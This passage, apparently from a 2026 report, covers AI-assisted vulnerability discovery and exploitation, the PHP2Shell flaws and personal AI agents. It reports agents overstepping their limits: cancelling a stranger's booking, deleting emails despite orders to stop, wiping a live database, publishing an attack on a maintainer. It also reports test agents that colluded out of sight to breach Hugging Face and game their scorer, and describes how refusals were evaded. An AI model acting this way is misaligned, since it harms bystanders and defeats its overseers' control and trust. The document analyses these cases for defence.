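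The Israeli company A Security avoided this problem by building new web applications for its test, with 14 flaws in each. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, both at least as many as the best of the five closed models. DeepSeek cost 81 cents per flaw, against at least $9.54 for the closed models, though these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports these results. A Security sells such scans, and it did not test any Anthropic models. Still, the results are what one would expect if finding ordinary website flaws is an ability with a ceiling, since Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to catch up on such abilities.

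### How a repair helps attackers

Once a software fix becomes visible, attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw, work out how to exploit it, and attack people who haven't installed the update. The time between the fix becoming visible and users installing it is called the patch gap. Attackers used to need scarce experts and a lot of time to develop these exploits. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

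In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) used 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser to test how much faster AI makes this work. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so a fix is visible before the version that contains it comes out. The median delay for these 18 was 19 days. The full patch gap is longer because users still have to restart the browser.

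Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 built exploits for two. On 21 flaws in Windows, where Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits for about $2,000 each, and none of the other models built any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could use 13 of those 14 to crash the machine.

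Xiao and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested their own company's models with safeguards off. In Firefox, they attacked only the engine that runs web code, without the browser's other layers of protection, so the eight Firefox exploits would not have been enough to take over somebody's computer.

If users need *g* days to install a fix and attackers need *t* days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for *g* − *t* days, or not at all if *t* is larger. With *g* at 19 days and *t* at 14, they are exposed for five days. If AI cuts *t* to half a day, they are exposed for 18.5 days, and *g* would have to fall to 5.5 days to bring the exposure back to five. Mozilla has already moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Windows computers on Microsoft's automatic update service typically aren't forced to restart until day 11, and many medical and industrial devices get updates far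 later.

### An open-weight model against Firefox

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI tried the same kind of attack on the complete Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users, using a model that anyone can download. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model, GLM-5.3, succeeded using about $1,000 of computing. It built a web page that, as soon as it loaded, could read any file on a visitor's computer, including saved passwords.

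GLM-5.3 did nearly all the work itself. It received the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools, whatever was public on the day of that version's release, and one instruction to look for fixes that users didn't have yet. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model recognised which ones mattered for security. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October.

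The six successes were not fully independent. In each one, GLM-5.3 used the same unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, according to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The patch gap alone therefore wasn't enough for a complete attack. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October, which presumably stopped all six attacks.

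The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. This is good evidence that strong engineering can raise the price of an attack a hundredfold, although a better model might still succeed. But Chrome is still vulnerable to cheap models. Anthropic's researchers pointed a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined them into an exploit for one type of computer in eight hours, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

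### Repairing flaws as well as finding them

Testing only how well AI finds software vulnerabilities can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because defenders also have to write a patch that fixes the vulnerability without breaking anything else, and then get people to install it.

Mozilla and Anthropic have used AI for defence on a large scale, but not in a controlled test. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026). Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, the first with a repair that Claude wrote and people checked. Claude was then much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and the exploit that Ben Asher's team describes worked only in a test setting. Mozilla later searched with the stronger Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*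 (2026), AI covered ways out of the sandbox far more thoroughly than the usual method of feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs.

Several months after that search, GLM-5.3 still escaped the sandbox, either because Mythos Preview had missed the flaw or because newer code had introduced it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, defenders win once they have found nearly all the flaws. Even a well-funded browser maker with early access to the best AI had evidently not reached that point.

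The best controlled comparisons of attack and repair date from 2025. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 40 flaws in real software for which companies had paid rewards. When told about the flaws, OpenAI's Codex repaired 90% and exploited 32.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Every system did much worse when it had to find a flaw itself. A repair counted if it stopped the known attack and the software still passed its tests, which is an easier standard to meet than satisfying the people who maintain the software.

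DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the whole process in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 (77%) of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11. The average cost per task was about $152.

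Both results are encouraging for defenders because repair was easier than attack once somebody knew about the flaw. But exploiting flaws is the skill that has improved most since then, and no published test seems to compare attack and repair for a 2026 model. People may also become the bottleneck, because somebody would have to review and release the repairs even if AI wrote every one perfectly. Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, about nine per project, and volunteers maintain many such projects.

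Every published fix also opens a new patch gap. A project that uses AI to fix a hundred flaws gives attackers hints about all of them, and users could be in more danger for a while unless they install the fixes quickly. Epoch AI therefore advises developers to ship fixes sooner and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. Xiao and colleagues would rather prevent flaws than patch them faster, for example by rewriting critical programs in languages that rule out whole classes of mistake, which is lasting prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense.

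### Test ranges and real networks

AISI builds its practice networks with a route to the goal. No defenders watch these networks, and nothing happens to an attacker who sets off an alarm. If the defenders of a real network had a 5% chance of noticing each step of an attack, even a model that never made a mistake would have about a 19% chance (0.95³²) of getting through 32 steps unnoticed. A real attacker also has to choose a victim, deliver the exploit, stay hidden and turn the access into money or damage.

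A contest on live systems is closer to reality. In summer 2026 the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month competition on HackerOne, a service through which organisations pay outsiders to find security flaws in their systems. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the targets included networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. But Tenzai's staff are professionals and the organisations had invited the attempts, so the criminal attacks of 2026 are better evidence of what less skilled people do with these models.

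Tests can also understate the danger. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and it stopped each attempt after a fixed amount of computing. A criminal can keep going and try thousands of networks until they find a badly defended one.

### From one user to millions of owners

The biology trial measured how much AI helps an average novice, but stability when everyone owns a capable AI depends on how much it helps a few unusual people. If AI enabled one user in 10,000 to complete an attack they couldn't otherwise manage, and made no difference to the rest, a trial with 77 AI users would have a 99% chance of including no such person. No laboratory trial of practical size could rule out an effect this small. Yet in the earlier example of rare attackers, where 80 people a year attempt mass destruction, it would cause an extra 0.008 catastrophes a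 year, 80 times that example's target.

The trial also doesn't show how many people would try to cause harm, because the researchers paid participants by the hour to attempt something harmless. If everyone owned an AI that offered patient help, some people might try who otherwise wouldn't have. Others might lose interest after a few frustrating weeks, as the trial's low success rate suggests. Tests of skill don't measure either effect.

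For software, the average user matters even less, because one person can build an exploit and share it with everyone else. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 failed in about 88% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one working exploit 72% of the time, and that exploit would work on every computer without the fix. The fix can be copied just as easily. By contrast, everyone who makes a pathogen needs a laboratory and the manual skill to do the work, although a contagious pathogen then spreads by itself.

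## What happened when hacking-capable models became free to download

Since August 2026, anyone with enough hardware has been able to download a model that builds working exploits. By early December, there had been a flood of newly discovered flaws and some alarming weeks, but much less known damage than some people had predicted. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the open models, because closed models were improving at the same time, and attackers and defenders used both kinds.

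### From a restricted release to a free download

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to trusted defenders so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That figure includes vulnerabilities whether or not they were fixed.

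Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. Some only had to say they wanted to protect their company. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that much of the AI-written malware in circulation wasn't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

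GLM-5.2 helped defenders too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share open models, the leading American models refused to help investigate. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained on hacking tasks. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at these tasks. During that time it would test and strengthen the safeguards, and only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai argued that an open world needs an "open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also admitted that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

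Two weeks is very little time to repair software, and the safeguards were weak. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past them 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI had a similar experience when Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. The model never refused, although they described the work as a security exercise.

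### Two old flaws in PHP

The most alarming flaws of the year became public in October. They were in PHP, a programming language that web servers use to assemble pages. About 70% of websites run on it, including WordPress blogs and Wikipedia.

PHP limits the memory each request can use. If a request reaches the limit, PHP jumps straight to cleaning up, even if it was halfway through writing a piece of data. The clean-up code then treats the unfinished data as complete. An attacker who makes a request run out of memory at the right moment, with the right content in the right place, can make the server run commands they choose. The other flaw appears after a fatal error, when PHP can keep using memory it has already released. Neither attack requires a password. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

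A researcher found a similar bug in 2004, and a developer noticed signs of this one while fixing problems found in a 2024 security audit. The PHP team says in @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) that nobody could show how to attack the flaw, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and clearer dangers took priority. The team now calls the delay an organisational failure. The team also had only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

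Researchers using AI found an attack on PHP in under two weeks. The Californian security company Calif started auditing PHP on 30 July at the PHP Foundation's request, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI's own researchers reported the same underlying flaw that day. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found another line of attack on 24 August.

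The security consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person decided where the AI should look. But the AI turned a known, minor bug into a way of taking over servers. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one".

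Repairing the flaws took ten weeks because they were in the core of PHP, where a careless fix could have slowed websites or broken other software that depends on PHP.

### The secret gets out

The PHP team planned to publish the fix on 22 October, after giving it in confidence to the companies that package PHP for users. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. One person who posted them was a self-employed consultant whose contact had said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, but the security company Chainguard published fixed copies more than six hours before the new release time, which opened the patch gap while most users had no fix to install.

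Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi (2026). Chainguard had at first heard only that something was coming in PHP, and that same night it found the flaw by asking a frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". If this is typical, a rumour of a flaw is now almost as useful to an attacker as the technical details.

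Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and one of them recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before they became public. Either the details had already leaked or the attacker had found the flaws independently.

The American National Security Agency and its British counterpart told organisations to take their websites offline if they couldn't install the fix at once. Britain took down 32 government services, largely as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its guidance, and the Internet Archive was offline for a time. Most of the disruption the public noticed probably came from precautions like these rather than attacks.

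### Attempts and victims

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the first 45 minutes, and millions soon after. About three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

The best-documented campaign hit firewalls, which guard the edge of a network. Many of them run PHP for their settings page, and their owners can easily forget this. According to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*, the attackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240 that looked vulnerable and broke into 24 (10% of the likely targets and about 0.1% of those scanned), plus one internal server. At an organisation linked to the American government, they went further into the network and stole an account password.

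An exploit that works on one PHP server rarely works on the next because it has to fit the way each server arranges its memory, and a wrong guess crashes the process. Many of the exploits in circulation were also useless. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said that people without the expertise to make them work had clearly produced many of them with AI. Easy access to AI seems to have increased attempts far more than successes.

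This obstacle may not last. The security company Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested could not. Spending hours on each target seriously limits a human expert, but many copies of a model can work at once. If each target takes five hours, a thousand copies could prepare exploits for 4,800 targets a day.

The press called the month "Black October" because other serious problems became public in the same week as PHP2Shell. The table is based on Hacktron's end-of-month summary.

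| Software | When the fix or block came | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | Attempts everywhere; 24 firewalls and one server taken over |
| Brotli, which decompresses web data | 21 October | Confirmed by the American government, with few details |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Software installed to mine cryptocurrency; number of victims unknown |
| GitLab, which stores source code | 21 October | None reported for this flaw; attempts against an earlier one |
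| Website certificates from eMudhra | Within two hours of the report on 17 October | None known |

Attackers using AI had more success elsewhere. In October, Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described a hacker who used an AI tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, lists both cases, along with an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part in that attack, but the security company Claroty used AI to build exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. On 25 November, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added three flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers to its list of flaws that hackers are using, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers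 ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026).

None of these figures measures how much harm the attacks did. As Beek points out, counts of attempts and exposed machines don't show how many servers attackers got into. PHP2Shell can also leak passwords even when an attacker fails to take over the server, so some break-ins may be discovered months later.

Official reviews have only begun. CISA published a four-year strategy on 26 October and gave itself 180 days to write an implementation plan, according to GitLab's *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). A new White House task force has agreed to commission a report on the risks of AI, including hacking.

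### A hundred thousand flaws

Security researchers give each publicly disclosed flaw a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. According to Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to attack* (2026), the researcher Jerry Gamblin calculated that the catalogue took eighteen and a half years to reach its first 100,000 entries but gained 100,000 in the first 322 days of 2026. ITPro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) puts the year's total at just over 67,000 by mid-September, or roughly 260 a day. If both counts cover the same entries, the rate rose to about 500 a day over the next two months.

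Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of flaws, and he sees no sign that the share is rising. But 5% of 100,000 flaws is still 5,000, and Daniel adds that criminals now start using a flaw within hours or days instead of months.

The number of reports is itself a burden. Between July and October, the PHP team published 15 numbered flaws and also handled more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Chuck Davis warns in *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem*, published by Between The Hacks, that defenders can no longer tell what to fix first if every flaw counts as an emergency.

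### Open models explain only part of it

People used closed models to find most of the flaws that made the news. Researchers attacked PHP with models from OpenAI and Google, and Microsoft's largest update ever fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many apparently discovered with Claude. People have used Z.ai's open models to find flaws too, but banning open weights would not have prevented the October emergency.

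Attackers also used closed models. The group that broke into the firewalls had Claude Code on its machines as well as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, though no direct evidence shows that any of these models wrote the exploit. Mother Jones relays a report that hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America with models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI. The hackers apparently convinced the models that they were taking part in harmless tests.

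These cases may understate the role of open models. No provider can report what a criminal does with a downloaded model, so investigators learn about it only if they get hold of the attacker's computer.

Open models also helped with repairs. The Internet Archive used Claude to adapt the fixes to its older versions of PHP, then used models on its own machines to simulate attacks on the result.

### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

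In April, several people who follow AI closely expected much worse if a model like Mythos Preview got out. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Mowshowitz expected attackers to find unknown flaws in essentially all software, and chaos to follow. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

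Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, disagreed. A few weeks before Black October, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights in April. He expected more attacks as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden jump in danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which had reached a similar level, had been public for over a month with little sign of change.

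Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to be forced to make an expensive change in how it works. He distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure failing. He also pointed out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get people to visit the web page containing it.

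As of early December, events still fit Lambert's view. In the most costly case he mentions, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals in late October because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. But hackers were robbing such exchanges long before AI could help, so he doesn't treat the case as good evidence of a new danger.

However, events since August cannot prove Lambert right about April. Defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to repair software before GLM-5.3 was released, and an open release of Mythos in April would have given them no such lead. At that point, nobody had started auditing PHP for the flaw, and Mozilla had not finished its big search of Firefox. Defenders would have had the open model too, including volunteers who had no access to Glasswing. But a flaw takes longer to repair than to exploit, so an open Mythos in April would probably have done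 more damage than GLM-5.3 did in the autumn, though nobody knows how much more.

People who expected disaster can also argue that it is too early to judge. If Hacktron is right, the open models available in October could not yet do the hardest part of the PHP attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro has come out since, and early results suggest it may be better at such work than GLM-5.3. Jason Clinton, a security specialist at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things would get much worse before they got better, and that defenders had to hold on for about 18 months. Anthropic sells tools to defenders, but Clinton asked company boards to pay for basic security, not for AI.

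### What the head start achieved

Glasswing found 10,000 flaws in a few months, which is a substantial result. Attackers with GLM-5.3 could have found some of them. The benefit is easy to underrate because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen.

Defenders did not use the time well everywhere. PHP runs most of the web, yet its audit began 114 days after Anthropic's announcement. From there it took 83 days to find the flaws and publish the repair. If an equally successful audit had started on 7 April, the repair would have been ready on 29 June, weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In reality, the open model was already public during much of the repair work. (The comparison may be unfair, because the OpenAI model that found the flaw came out only in July, and Mythos Preview might have missed it.)

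Many server owners were also slow to install the fix. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports figures from the scanning company Censys for nearly a week after the PHP release. Of the PHP services that reveal their version, 11.2 million had the fix and 32.5 million did not. Updates surged for two days and then fell sharply. In mid-November, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). These unpatched counts are probably too high, because some suppliers fix PHP without changing the version number. Wiz, which counts machines differently, found that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

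Companies used to have good reason to delay updates, because an update can break something. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of causing a failure that costs $1 million, for an expected cost of $10,000. If waiting a month to test it adds a 0.01% chance of a $50 million attack, the expected cost of waiting is $5,000, so waiting is cheaper. If AI raises that chance to 0.1%, the expected cost of waiting rises to $50,000, and installing the update at once is cheaper. Many companies haven't adjusted yet. Verizon found that the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers were already using had risen from 32 days to 43.

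Protection arrived fastest where one organisation could act for everybody. Cloudflare deployed filters against PHP2Shell for its customers' sites, including those on free plans, nine hours before the flaws became public. Google's Chrome browser blocked the eMudhra keys within two hours of the report. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants both decentralised ownership and good defence, because these protections were fast as a result of being centralised.

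### Are the flaws running out?

Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, has compared the flood of reports to a cleansing forest fire. On this view, old software contains a limited number of flaws, AI is quickly working through them, and new software will be safer because developers can check code before they release it. Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy expects more old bugs to surface, but says there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If they are right, the danger is temporary and a well-timed head start could get the world through it.

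The overlap between different teams' findings is better evidence here than the rising number of reports, which can't settle the question because people are also searching harder with better models. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the total number is roughly *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. If two teams each find 20 flaws and share 10, there are probably about 40 in total. If they share only two, the total is probably nearer 200.

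Calif, OpenAI and Chainguard all found the same PHP flaw, but this overlap makes the number of remaining flaws look smaller than it is, because the three did not search independently. Calif was using OpenAI's tools, and Chainguard had heard a rumour about where to look. Teams with similar models will also tend to find the same easy flaws first.

The next PHP release showed that many flaws remained. On 19 November the PHP team fixed 18 numbered flaws and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*, whose list includes the October pair. One of the flaws, found with a frontier model and nicknamed phpAfterShell, affects every supported version and can also let an attacker take over a server. Two others exist only in PHP 8.5, the newest version then in general use, so programmers had added them recently.

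Better models can also increase the number of exploitable flaws. The PHP flaw was not a danger in 2024 because nobody could exploit it. Every old bug report dismissed as harmless may deserve another look each time models improve.

The supply of easily found flaws in a given piece of old code is probably limited, but the total won't shrink for long unless developers stop adding new ones. One way to avoid adding them is formal verification, in which developers state mathematically what a program should do and then prove that it does so for every possible input, not just those tested. This used to take too much expert labour for most software. On 22 October Anthropic said it had applied the method to over 100 open-source libraries and found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed.

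The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan, who works on formal verification, is hopeful about the method, but notes that someone has to check that the mathematical statement captures what the developers want. Every proof also simplifies the system it describes, so it can miss flaws that its assumptions rule out. A proof about PHP that assumed memory never ran out would have missed the out-of-memory flaw. Sundararajan also worries that AI companies can profit from both attack and defense.

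### Software that nobody will repair

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thinks that defenders can "just patch all the bugs". He expects AI to find kinds of flaw that people have hardly considered, including in hardware, and says the whole approach to defence will have to change. Part of that change is already standard advice, though few organisations follow it. Card recommends assuming that unknown flaws exist and locking servers down so that an attacker gains very little from any single flaw.

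A lot of software also has no one maintaining it. Most of the vulnerable servers Censys counted ran PHP 7.4, which had received its last regular update four years earlier. The PHP team published the source code of a minimal fix for a few old versions, but somebody still has to install it. Other copies of PHP are hidden inside products. At the end of October, the Dutch cyber agency was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed that 218 were vulnerable, and only 144 had a fix.

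Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has therefore suggested that governments might need to monitor infrastructure across the internet and perhaps repair vulnerable servers themselves. There is a small precedent from 2021, when the FBI got a court's permission to enter hundreds of American email servers and delete back doors that hackers had left there, though it did not repair the flaw the hackers had used.

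Repairing other people's servers would be a much bigger step. A government that installed the wrong update could shut down a hospital, and the access it needed would be a valuable target for spies. One country also could not do the job alone. The United States hosts 10.3 million of the 32.5 million services that Censys found vulnerable, so even an American agency with full powers at home would leave more than two-thirds of them untouched. Still, government repairs could protect people from badly defended machines without restricting who can own an AI, though they would restrict the owners of servers.

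## Personal AI agents and harm that no owner intended

Most of the damage from AI-assisted hacking in 2026 came from people who meant to cause it. But private owners could also make the world unstable without meaning to. An AI agent, which is a model that acts through other software, may do things its owner never asked for. Many agents may cause damage together even if each does its own job well. Owners may also hand more and more decisions to AI because those who refuse fall behind.

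### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Many of the best-documented accidents involve OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and online accounts. Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025. By August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and programmers had made 81,000 copies of its code to work on, according to Cochran's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. GitHub calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026. But stars don't show how many people use the program, and without a reliable count of users nobody can work out how often these agents go wrong.

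OpenClaw is software that passes its owner's requests to an AI model, often a rented one such as Claude, and carries out the model's instructions. Users who rent the model only partly own a capable AI, because they control the agent but the company that provides the model can cut off their access.

In August 2026 Australian media reported that a man named Andrew had asked his OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. Within minutes the agent found a way to book classes weeks earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI Genie in the Wild* that the agent discovered the booking system didn't check whose reservation a user was cancelling. It tested this on the person in first place, who lost their spot. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Incident Database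 (*Incident 1642*).

Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent did part of it. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), notes that he hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it. The agency calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve the agents' actions.

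Telling an agent to ask for approval is a weak safeguard if the instruction exists only as text in a conversation, because the agent can lose it. In February, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and told it to check with her before acting. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), it tried to delete her emails without asking and ignored her repeated instructions to stop, so she had to shut it down on the computer that was running it. Yue said the agent had lost her original instruction during "context compaction", when the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory.

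People may also have no time to object. In April a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, using a password-like token it had found in an unrelated file (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*). A private owner's agent could find a stray token just as easily.

An AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular program for drawing charts, after he rejected code it had submitted. Its anonymous operator later came forward and described the project as a social experiment. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, the operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it beforehand. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long,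 such as "you respond, dont ask me".

The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be an asshole. OpenClaw lets agents edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh, the victim, thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction. He puts the remaining 25% on somebody having intended the harm, with 20% for the operator having directed or approved the attack and 5% for a human having written it while posing as an AI.

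The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider can do less by cutting off a user if the user can spread the work across several providers.

Accidents of this size would not destabilise a society, even if there were thousands a day. Each one hurts a few people, and others can learn from it. A fault that many agents share would be more dangerous. If a billion people ran the same agent program and an update introduced a bug like the one Yue described, many agents could lose their owners' instructions in the same week.

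### Poor security or independent aims?

Sceptics blame such incidents on careless engineering, and there has been plenty of it. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) reports that bad settings and software flaws left tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems open to intruders. An earlier entry in the same incident monitor, *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), counts over 1,800 that leaked passwords, keys or other sensitive data. AI software wrote both summaries from news reports, so the figures are no more reliable than those reports.

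In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied complaints about OpenClaw from users and developers. They found that only 162 of more than 25,000 Reddit posts were relevant to security. Of 358 reports that developers had labelled as security problems, 180 described a concrete concern. They attributed the problems to the software's repeated failure to separate what it should trust, such as an owner's instruction, from what it shouldn't, such as a stranger's email, rather than to isolated bugs. Wang and colleagues similarly consider the weaknesses part of how these agents are built, which suggests that a few repairs won't remove them.

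The argument over aims is mostly about a much larger incident, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running those agents in a test of hacking skill, and they did not belong to private owners. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

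Together, the agents achieved things that one agent probably could not have. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test but gave the others useful information. They were also hard to disrupt. When OpenAI staff dealing with a server outage wiped an earlier message board without knowing it existed, the agents found another way to communicate within two days, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

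An essay in Breakthrough Journal, whose two writers say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that these agents acted of their own volition. It attributes their behavior to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, and to OpenAI then giving them impossible tasks, a huge computing budget and a badly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The investigators' account supports part of this, since the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

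Andrew and Yue were ordinary users, and Andrew's agent ran on a commercially released model, so the essay goes too far in claiming that every high-profile incident involved models under test. The essay also calls misalignment incoherent because people use the word both for models that follow harmful instructions and for models that ignore harmless ones. Intent alignment avoids this confusion because it depends only on the owner's wishes. By that standard, an agent that helps its owner make a weapon is aligned, and Yue's agent was not.

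The sceptics still seem mostly right that agents don't have independent aims. In every case above, the agent improvised ways to reach a goal that a person had set. The closest thing to an exception is the investigators' finding that the Hugging Face agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", which OpenAI presumably had not asked for. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

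But poor security is little reassurance as an explanation if everyone owns a capable AI. OpenAI has a large security staff and still lost control of its test. Most private owners would have weaker protection and nobody monitoring their agents. They would also have far less computing power, so an accident on this scale would require many owners' agents working together, or the agents of one very rich owner.

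### When many agents meet

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes three ways in which a group of agents can fail:

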